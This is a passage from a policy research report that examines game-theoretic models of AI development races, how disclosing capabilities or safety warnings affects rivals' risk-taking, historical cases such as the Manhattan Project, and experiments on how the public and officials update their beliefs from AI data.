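Doubling μ cuts the danger to a quarter if teams know only their own capability, but only to about half if they also know their rival's. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that is proportional to 1/μ². When capabilities are public, recklessness requires only that the teams be close in capability, and the chance of that is roughly proportional to 1/μ.

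However, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when there is less enmity between teams and a narrower range of capability, as in the third row. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share what they know in such conditions and to keep it secret in others, though they noted that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

Total ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in this model, but it isn't a realistic policy. Developers know a lot about their own systems, so publication could change only how much they know about one another. The last row also suggests that knowledge about rivals may matter less than the number of competitors. With five teams, learning about rivals barely changes the danger, whereas going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67% even if everyone knows everything.

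### When luck plays a part

In reality the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the trade-off between safety and speed but made winning a matter of probability. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s. Its performance is k = x − s, and state i beats state j with probability

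e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the race's decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, both rivals are equally likely to win. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the best score always wins.

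Decisiveness determines what a state gains by cutting corners. If two states are level, giving up 0.01 of safety raises a state's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point at m = 1 and by about five points at m = 20. Against this the state has to set the greater risk of disaster if it does win. Writing enmity as η, its expected payoff is

sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × P(j wins).

When two states are equally capable and know it, the model gives a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1 (full safety). With η = 0.9, they take every precaution until m reaches about 2.2. At m = 6, their safety has fallen to 0.37, which means a 63% chance of disaster, and at m = 20 the chance is 89%.

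Disclosure can also reveal a large gap. With m still at 6, a state that learns it is ahead by 1 in capability takes every precaution, yet wins about 85% of the time. The weaker state cuts corners but rarely wins, and the overall chance of disaster is about 10%.

Disclosure thus leads rivals to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. Keeping capabilities private prevents rivals from learning that they are close, but it also leaves a strong state unable to tell whether it has a comfortable lead. A weak state then gambles because its rival might also be weak.

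Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of rivals' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness, the degree to which performance rather than luck determines the winner, is high. In their simulation, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and η = 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness (m) exceeds about 6. Rivals that know they are nearly equal are the most sensitive to decisiveness, because a tiny difference in performance can settle their race only if luck plays almost no part. Once luck matters more, they quickly restore their precautions. States that don't know their rival's capability expect a wider gap, so a little more luck changes their behaviour less.

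Even above that level, public knowledge need not add much danger. The difference disappears again when the better performer always wins. For the same values of μ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give a 49% chance of disaster whether capabilities are private or public. The difference would be greater with a wider range of capabilities.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argued that their result fits the behaviour of leading AI laboratories, which regularly published their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to what the earlier model predicts. This is suggestive, but laboratories may publish for other reasons, such as recruiting staff, and nobody can observe how safe they would have been if they had kept their capabilities secret. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also cautioned readers against relying too much on any one model,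 including their own.

The theory is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured m. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when a field is new and nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when progress comes from improving a known method. In 2023 they treated talk of imminent transformative AI as media hype and warned that believing it could make a race needlessly dangerous. Rapid progress since then has made that view less convincing. If developers now have good reason to think that more computing power reliably produces a better model, m may have risen towards the range in which openness between close rivals does harm.

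### The race for the atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, to illustrate the harm that ignorance of a rival's progress can do. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The project team showed that this was improbable, but some members worried until the first test in July 1945. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got.

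Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would have done nothing. TIME traces this remark to a 1947 *Newsweek* article. Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote it to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died in 1945.

Einstein regretted his own letter, but according to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*, he called his part in the bomb "quite indirect", so his regret does not establish that better information would have stopped the project. The timing of what the Allies learned provides stronger but mixed evidence. The Nuclear Museum reports that by the end of 1942 the Germans had judged a bomb project unlikely to succeed, while the Manhattan Project's leaders still feared that Germany would build a bomb. If the Americans had known of the German assessment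 then, they might have felt able to go more slowly.

The Allies learned that Germany had no atomic weapons before the American bomb was ready. Samuel Goudsmit led the Alsos Mission, an Allied search for German nuclear research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, quotes him as saying that his team found documentary proof in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. The American project continued. By then the United States had invested heavily in the bomb and was still at war with Japan, so the news about Germany was no longer enough reason to stop.

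Decisiveness can also change during a race, as it did in this one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and the government greatly increased its funding. In the model, a race this decisive makes disclosure more dangerous on average across all possible gaps between rivals. But the gap between America and Germany was large, so disclosure would probably have calmed this race.

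Sputnik had the opposite effect. The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in October 1957 showed the American government that it had underestimated its rival, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite programme. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a case in which public knowledge set off a race between close rivals, though they accept that the race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

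### Warnings that reveal progress

In the models discussed so far, capability is either secret or public, and developers don't choose which. In practice, developers decide what to disclose, and their rivals can draw conclusions from that decision. When a laboratory warns that its unreleased model has a dangerous capability, it also suggests to rivals that it has built a model that advanced.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a hazard and chooses whether to publish it. The warning proves that the hazard exists but does not directly reveal the laboratory's progress. Outside defenders respond by taking precautions, such as fixing vulnerable software. A rival also sees the warning and decides whether to bring forward its next research investment.

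The rival knows that laboratories with such evidence are advanced with probability q. It has more to gain from chasing an advanced laboratory, so speeding up is worthwhile only if it believes the warning laboratory is advanced with probability at least u. The warning laboratory gains b from reporting and loses an amount uniformly distributed between 0 and C. If the rival speeds up, the warning laboratory also loses K_H if it is advanced and K_L if it is not. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect.

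In this example, q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_H = 2, K_L = 1 and C = 4, and x is the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning. An advanced laboratory reports if its cost is below b − 2x, and a less advanced one reports if its cost is below b − x.

At b = 1, the rival cannot settle on a simple rule. If it never sped up, a quarter of each type would report, the rival would put the chance of an advanced sender at 60%, and it would want to speed up after all. If it always sped up, no laboratory would find reporting worthwhile. The equilibrium therefore has to leave the rival indifferent, with its belief at exactly 50%. This requires

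0.6 × (b − 2x) = 0.4 × (b − x),

which gives x = b/4. Raising b has the following effects:

| | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard they have found | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| Less advanced laboratories that report a hazard they have found | 18.75% | 28.1% |
| Rival's belief that a reporting laboratory is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 25% | 37.5% |

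When the reward is greater, laboratories send 50% more warnings, and each warning is more likely to make the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up more than twice as often. Checking only whether the warnings were true and what kind of laboratory sent them would not reveal either change.

(At b = 1 there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because the rival would treat any warning as proof of an advanced laboratory. Ding rules this out with a stricter test of which beliefs are reasonable.)

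A warning lowers the risk of an accident if the defenders' precautions reduce it by more than the rival's response adds. Suppose the precautions cut the risk by 3 percentage points and a rival that speeds up adds 10. At b = 1, the rival's response adds 2.5 points on average (10 × 0.25), so the average warning lowers the risk by 0.5 points. At b = 1.5, the response adds 3.75 points on average, so the average warning raises the risk by 0.75 points.

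Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce expected risk if the laboratory's only benefit from reporting is a smaller chance of an accident that would also harm it. Such a laboratory spends resources to verify the hazard and accepts the competitive loss, so it would report only if the resulting precautions outweighed the added danger. Outside rewards remove this guarantee, because a laboratory might then warn for the publicity or the subsidy. A limited reward can still reduce risk when the laboratory would lose little in an accident and would otherwise report too rarely.

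The guarantee also depends on the laboratory and the public facing the same accident. If a warning protected the laboratory's customers while the rival's haste endangered other people, the laboratory's willingness to report would be much weaker evidence that reporting serves the public interest.

Confidential reports to defenders can still protect while provoking the rival less often. In Ding's numerical example, these reports protect somewhat less well, but adding them alongside public warnings cuts the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up, from about 61% to 8%, and makes the total reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

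If an outside evaluator published every hazard it found in unreleased models, laboratories could no longer choose which findings came out. In the example above, a report would bring the rival's belief to 60%, above its threshold, so it would always speed up. More defenders would receive warnings, but each warning would raise risk by seven points instead of lowering it. This calculation applies to unreleased models. The rival would learn much less from a report about a model that anyone can already buy and test.

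Ding gives two recent episodes as background. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity tools, though public records do not show that the warning changed its release schedule. OpenAI has also reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The second episode makes Ding's assumption about rivals plausible, but it involved a rumour about one competitor, so separate evidence is needed to show whether published trend data have sped up AI.

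### How much of this applies to trend data

In all three models, the outcome depends on what a developer learns about a particular rival. Much trend data contains little information of this kind. The growth rate of training compute shows a developer how fast the field is moving, but not whether its closest competitor is a month behind or a year ahead. Such averages could not set off the race between near-equals that makes public knowledge dangerous.

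Trend data that don't reveal any laboratory's position could still influence how reliably developers think extra spending buys a lead. A long, smooth relationship between computing power and performance suggests that it does so reliably, which makes cutting corners more attractive in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Erratic results, or several different methods reaching the same performance, would suggest the opposite. Trend data might therefore raise or lower the danger, and reporting the scatter around a trend honestly may matter as much as reporting the trend itself.

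Some published data do identify rivals. A capability index ranks named AI models, and Epoch AI's data-centre estimates cover individual sites, so both come closer to the information rivals have in the theoretical models. But rankings usually cover released models, which a competitor can test for itself, and omit any better ones that developers are still using internally. A leading developer may learn more from estimates of data centres under construction, because these indicate a rival's future capacity.

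If leaders learn little, those further back will be most affected. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and their rivals' earlier moves, while their measured appetite for risk did not significantly predict those choices. The analyses were exploratory, and a game only approximates a company's incentives, but the results support the assumption that knowing one's place in a race can change how much risk one takes.

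Trend data might also persuade new competitors to enter, which was one of the Manifund funder's worries. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix the number of states and their budgets, and Ding's model has only one rival, so neither covers this. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, adding three teams did far more damage than giving existing teams better information, so new entrants may matter more than better-informed leaders.

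### Outsiders and agreements

In these models, nobody outside the race can change its rules. Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's contain only the competitors, and the defenders in Ding's only respond to warnings. The models leave out regulators and voters, who are among the main people that publishers of AI data hope to inform. In the case above where two equal states face a 63% chance of disaster, a regulation that held both to a safety level of 0.8 would reduce it to 20%, whatever they knew about each other. If published data made such a rule more likely, the benefit could exceed the harm from a closer race. The models can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

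*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how market structure and resources affect a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, firms in a large enough market race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Consolidation, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit themselves can improve the outcome in some circumstances. Policymakers might therefore do more to improve the outcome by changing what firms stand to gain than by controlling the information they have.

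The models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Ding also leave out agreements between rivals. A firm that has promised to slow down wants information about its rival so that it can check whether the rival is keeping the same promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop AI at any speed while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If either firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this risk by moving no faster than the safety research, provided that neither expects to gain by going faster.

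Secrecy makes it more tempting for a firm to abandon mutual restraint. Suppose a rival can observe a firm's progress only when the firm deploys a model, six months after developing it, and doing safety research slows a firm to half its top speed. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed before its rival can respond. If the danger is slight, firms won't restrain themselves permanently even when the delay is very short. If the danger is moderate, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is great enough, restraint can last however long the delay is. Racing remains possible in all three cases.

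Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator working inside the company. Rankings of released models would not reveal this progress any sooner. Satellite images might show a sudden expansion in computing capacity, but not what a firm was training with it.

Faster monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. The firms can cooperate by both stopping at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. Quick detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival soon sees it and stops too. But it also reduces what a firm loses by breaking an agreement to stop together,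 since the firm can keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The firms can stop together if detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, and stopping first becomes worthwhile if detection takes less than about 0.56. Between those values, both firms race for ever. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore prevent the firms from stopping together without making it worthwhile for either to stop first.

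Some agreements may need less information. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a lagging competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of winning are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two competitors is neither too large nor too small. However, neither side needs perfect monitoring. The laggard can still threaten to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so rough evidence about the gap may be enough.

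## Experiments: what data does to beliefs and decisions

Game-theoretic models of disclosure assume that people read a signal correctly and then act on it. Researchers can test both assumptions with an information treatment, which shows certain facts to a randomly chosen group and not to others. If the two groups then differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the facts.

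No experiment seems to have given some decision-makers years of AI trend data while keeping the data from others. The closest experiments gave people a forecast, a short text or a few official figures, and most measured only what people said they believed or wanted.

### Telling the public about AI

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in jobs from legal clerk to nurse. The forecast year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

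The forecasts in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) together made people modestly more concerned about unemployment but, according to the abstract, did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Forecasts with earlier dates caused no more alarm than those with later ones. Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about job loss by itself. This may be because people found it more credible, Menon and Zhang suggest.

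Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so it is hard to say at which step the data failed to influence decisions. People may have believed that such AI would arrive in 2026 and still wanted no new policy. Or they may not have believed it, in which case their beliefs changed too little to show whether beliefs affect policy views. The experiment could also have missed modest effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, a comparison of two such groups has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 8 percentage points.

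A larger experiment did find effects smaller than that. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some of them read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one by 4.0, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education.

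These statements contained promises and arguments, so the experiment tested political persuasion more than the effect of data. But Battiston and colleagues also measured behavior by offering respondents a choice of real petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they intended to sign one, and about 3% signed. Most experiments on AI information record only stated intentions.

The survey also showed that most people know little about these technologies to begin with. Only 12% of the control group could say, to within five, how many industrial robots their country has per 1,000 workers. When asked to choose among three explanations of how large language models work, 24% picked the correct one (by prediction), less than the 33% expected from random guessing.

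Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how one-sided information about AI's environmental effects changes people's beliefs. Among 2,142 Americans, some read about AI's potential to save energy and monitor the environment, some read about its electricity use and emissions, and a control group read neither. On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (AI will help it), the control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4.

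Readers of the two texts thus ended up about 50 points apart in their beliefs, but only about 10 points apart, on a scale of the same length, in their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies. Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling changed more, rising by 15.4 points after the positive text and falling by 6.3 after the negative one. Whether the text cited a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

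People also applied what they read too broadly. The positive text dealt mostly with energy efficiency in buildings, yet its readers became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. Someone who reads that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling might overgeneralize in the same way. More encouragingly, every version of the text lowered readers' ratings of their own knowledge by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that respondents had not previously considered AI's energy use and energy savings together.

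### Getting officials' attention

Data can inform officials only if they notice it. In partnership with an AI think tank, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Others gave expert information and a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks and webinar sign-ups. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, but the difference between the two was not meaningful.

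A publisher of AI data therefore can't expect numbers to attract more attention than anecdotes, even on a technical subject. Legislatures with more resources also responded more. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) calls this a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most. Free data may most help officials who already have staff to read it. The experiment took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators may now be more willing to open an email about AI.

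*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment with 1,028 local officials. The researchers reminded some of the officials that children born today may live to 2100. Answers shifted by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance (p = 0.127). The reminder contained no facts about AI, so the experiment tested the effect of prompting officials to think further ahead and provides very little evidence about the effect of data. About half of the officials felt inadequately informed about AI, which suggests that many would welcome better information if it reached them.

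### People with a decision to make

The experiment most like publishing AI data involved German tax advisers. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) analysed answers that 1,736 of them gave between November 2024 and April 2025. Each adviser estimated, for four tax occupations, the share of core tasks that computers could already do. Randomly chosen advisers then saw their estimates beside official figures, which ranged from 57% for auditors to 100% for tax clerks. The figures came from the Job-Futuromat, an online tool run by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency.

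Anyone could already look these figures up online, but 99% of the advisers gave a lower figure for tax clerks. That comparison is a little unfair, because the official figure was 100% and nobody could overestimate it. But 89% of advisers were also below the official figure for auditors. The people the figures concerned had evidently either not seen them or not been convinced by them.

Showing the figures directly did change beliefs. Advisers who saw all four raised their estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. Brüll and colleagues estimate that a change of that size raised expected profit growth by 2.6 points and expected wage growth by only 0.3. The share of firms planning further staff training rose by about 5 points, from 76%. Plans to hire and dismiss people did not detectably change. Brüll and colleagues also matched the advisers to records from Germany's largest aggregator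 of job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies the advisers posted.

Whether hiring changed is the wrong test of the data's value, because an adviser who kept hiring may still have understood the figures. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, and many advisers explained that clients want to deal with a person. And the Job-Futuromat measures what computers could technically do, which is a poor guide to what firms will automate within three years.

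In Brazil, information changed policy. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors due to attend a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their municipality was sending such letters. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were, and attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points.

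Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised adoption by about 4 points. This smaller figure is the relevant one for a publisher, who can't make anyone read the data.

Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the mayors may have responded to something other than the evidence. The session may have introduced some of them to reminder letters or drawn their attention to tax compliance. But a third of the control group already used the letters, and attending did not increase the use of financial incentives, another common way of getting people to pay. The experiment can't rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked as well.

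The mayors also had an unusually easy decision. An organisation they trusted told them about a cheap policy with a measured effect, and they could adopt it largely on their own authority. A chart of training compute does not come with a recommended action, and possible responses to it, such as a licensing law or a national research programme, cost far more and need many people's agreement.

### How officials weigh evidence

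In another experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 Brazilian officials the results of studies on early-childhood programmes. On average, the officials would give up the equivalent of about $36 from an experimental budget to see a result, and more if the study was large. After seeing one, they typically moved their own estimate towards it, though about a quarter did not change their estimate.

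Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured whether people adjust their beliefs by the right amount. They ran experiments with policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly at workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where 162 of 526 eligible attendees took part. Each participant assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw a study result, and then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied both the result and its margin of error.

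They compared the answers with Bayes' rule. If a person's initial belief has variance v² and the study result has variance w², the person's estimate should move towards the result by the fraction

v² / (v² + w²).

Suppose v² is 1. A precise result with a variance of 0.25 should move the estimate 80% of the way to that result, and a noisy result with a variance of 4 should move it only 20%. Someone who gives too little weight to the margin of error might move their estimate 60% of the way for the precise result and 40% for the noisy one.

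Vivalt and Coville found this kind of error in all the groups, with no significant difference between policymakers and researchers. People also changed their beliefs more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse. Hjort and colleagues had found little evidence of such a bias among Brazilian officials, but their estimates were less precise and they had not randomly varied how good the news was.

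People in Vivalt and Coville's experiments also became too certain. The range they were 95% sure contained the true effect was 31% narrower than it should have been. For a normal distribution, that amounts to acting as if they had about twice as much information as they did. Good's theorem does not apply to readers who misjudge their evidence in this way.

People paid more attention to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of an equivalent confidence interval. For a time horizon or a benchmark score, the closest thing to a sample size is the number of tasks used to measure it, which publishers could print beside the result.

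Officials may also misread data that contradict their politics. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on how satisfied users were with competing providers of a service. Politicians were more likely to misread figures comparing public and private providers when they disliked the correct answer. Giving them more evidence increased the influence of their prior attitudes, although Baekgaard and colleagues had expected the opposite.

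Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, were more pessimistic, claiming that skill with numbers makes political bias worse. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of results from an invented study. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream looks successful because 223 is the largest number, but 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users. People who were good with numbers usually got this right. When the same numbers described gun control, they tended to get the correct answer only if it suited their politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among them.

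Later work has not supported the claim about skill. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) did not reproduce the greater bias among numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also found no link between numerical ability and political bias in a large, representative American sample. So there is no good reason to fear that teaching officials to read AI data will make them more partisan. The Danish result still holds because it does not depend on the claim about skill.

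People may so far have read AI data without much of this bias because parties have not divided over AI as they have over guns. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, people responded more to whichever statement, optimistic or pessimistic, went against their initial view of AI, so their opinions converged. Sensible readers would respond the same way, since surprising evidence should change people's views most.

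The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change* summarises a study in which people who firmly believed in man-made warming responded far more to unexpectedly bad forecasts than to unexpectedly good ones. Others responded more to the good ones, so mixed evidence could drive the groups apart. If attitudes to AI harden in a similar way, a chart that now brings readers' views closer together could start to divide them.

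### Reading a growth chart

Many AI trends are exponential, and people tend to underestimate exponential growth. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it reaches 125 times its starting level after three years. Someone who expects the first year's increase to repeat each year would predict 13 times the starting level.

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted several experiments on this mistake. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans tended to see the virus's growth as linear. Instructions on how to avoid the error raised both their estimates of its growth and their support for distancing. Better understanding did change policy views in this case, perhaps because people already agreed that infections were bad and that distancing reduced them, whereas they don't agree on what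 to do about growing compute.

Publishers usually draw exponential trends on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. On this scale, a curve can flatten even as the weekly increases get larger. For example, if total deaths rise from 1,000 to 4,000 in one week and to 12,000 in the next, weekly deaths rise from 3,000 to 8,000, but the curve flattens because the total quadrupled in the first week and tripled in the second.

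In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group, which also made worse predictions. However, a Canadian experiment by Sevi, Aviña and colleagues (2020) found that the choice of scale did not affect support for confinement, so misreading a chart doesn't always change which policies people support.

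A linear scale would not solve the problem for AI, because training compute has grown so much that all but the last few years would lie flat along the bottom of the chart. Readers could not see whether growth had sped up or slowed down. Describing the trend in words may help more. Schonger and Sele found in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* that people underestimated growth less when they were given a doubling time than when they were given a growth rate. Epoch AI gives both for training compute.

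Even so, readers may not grasp what a revised trend implies. METR's newer estimate raised the growth of time horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The yearly factor is only 50% higher, but compounded over three years, it raises total growth from 97-fold to 329-fold.

People also misjudge what a single test result implies about other tasks. In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), participants predicted ChatGPT's success on mathematics problems. Its success on these problems was unrelated to how hard humans find them, but participants expected it to fail on the ones that are hard for people, even after seeing many of its results. Time horizons may be especially prone to this kind of misreading because they rank tasks by how long they take a person. A reader could easily conclude that an AI with a two-hour horizon can do everything a person does in ten minutes.

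### A single text and years of open data

The experiments differ in what they gave people, how long they followed them, and which of the five links between data and better outcomes they tested.

| Experiment | What people received | Last thing measured | Links tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | A forecast date | Views in the same survey | Change in beliefs; stated policy preferences |
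| Battiston and colleagues | A political statement | Signatures on real petitions | Stated preferences; action |
| Brodeur and colleagues | A one-sided text | Views in the same survey | Change in beliefs; stated preferences |
| Schiff and Schiff | An email | Clicks and webinar sign-ups | Reach |
| Hatz and colleagues | A reminder about 2100 | Answers in the same survey | None directly, as it contained no data |
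| Brüll and colleagues | Official figures | Job advertisements | Change in beliefs; decisions |
| Hjort and colleagues (mayors) | A session on research | Policy 15–24 months later | Reach; change in beliefs; decisions |
| Vivalt and Coville | Study results | Beliefs straight afterwards | Understanding; change in beliefs |
| Baekgaard and colleagues | Satisfaction figures | Reading of the figures | Understanding |
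| Romano and colleagues | A chart of deaths | Answers in the same survey | Understanding; stated preferences |

None of them tested whether the data were accurate or whether better outcomes followed.

Menon and Zhang's participants read someone else's forecast, which they could only accept or reject. A person who follows a data series for years can check last year's extrapolation against this year's figure and learn how far to trust the publisher. The participants had no such record, and most had no decision to make that depended on the forecast date.

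A survey of opinions would also miss some of the ways specialists use data. An electricity planner might enter the growth rate of data-centre capacity into a model of demand, and a minister might then approve a new power line after seeing only the model's result. The data would have affected the decision without changing the minister's beliefs about AI. Hjort and colleagues similarly note that their own work could not capture the influence of research that gradually changes how people think or that reaches leaders through donors and citizens.

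A single text may do little to change specialists' beliefs, however. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of people with training or work experience in machine learning, who rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading. Their answers did not change significantly. They had probably seen most of the arguments before, whereas a new measurement could give them information they did not have.

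For these reasons, Menon and Zhang's result is weak evidence against open data. But experiments can also overstate how effective information would be in practice. Participants read what researchers give them, whereas the German tax advisers could have consulted the Job-Futuromat at any time and apparently took little notice of it.

Experiments on separate individuals also can't detect the harms that arise when everyone sees the same data, as in Morris and Shin's model and the models of technology races. A few hundred people who each read a text alone will not move a market or alarm a competitor. To detect these harms, researchers would have to randomly assign information to whole markets or groups of rivals. This is hardly possible for frontier AI because there is only one such group.

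Two trials registered in 2026 may add to the evidence on individuals. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people videos on how technology can replace workers or make them more productive, then record their policy views and whether they opted in to training. As registered, the trial tests economic explanations and includes no AI trend data. The June 2026 registry entry lists no results. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) is closer to this report's question because it is a trial of how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions about learning. The researchers withheld the design so that participants would not discover it, and scheduled the trial to end in September 2026.

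### Changed beliefs and better decisions

If all three of Menon and Zhang's forecasts had convinced their readers, at least two of the three groups would have ended up with a false belief, because at most one of the dates can be right. The experiment would still have looked like a success for information. Brodeur and colleagues moved people's views a long way, but in opposite directions from the same starting point, so at least one group must have moved away from the truth. Large effects in these studies are evidence that people's views of AI are easy to change, which should worry anyone who expects advocates to choose which facts people see.

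The tax advisers at least moved towards an official estimate. Whether this made them better informed depends on the estimate's accuracy and on whether they took it as a measure of what is technically possible or as a prediction about jobs.

The Brazilian experiment comes closest to showing that data led to better decisions. Earlier trials had found that reminder letters increase tax payments, so the mayors who adopted them probably collected more, although Hjort and colleagues did not measure revenue and the letters may have displaced some other useful policy. AI policy has no comparable body of trials. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast it is coming. Two ministers who understood the same AI growth figure perfectly might therefore choose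 opposite policies. An experiment would show that the data influenced both ministers, but not whether either chose well.

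## Forecasts and surveys: does shared data make people agree and be right?

Most experiments on information end within minutes, too soon to show whether anyone's expectations about AI became more accurate. Forecasting tournaments and panels run long enough for researchers to compare forecasts with what happened. Many participants also follow AI closely and can look up the same compute estimates, benchmark scores and time horizons. If open data made people accurate, or at least made them agree, it should do so first among these participants.

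### A tournament before ChatGPT
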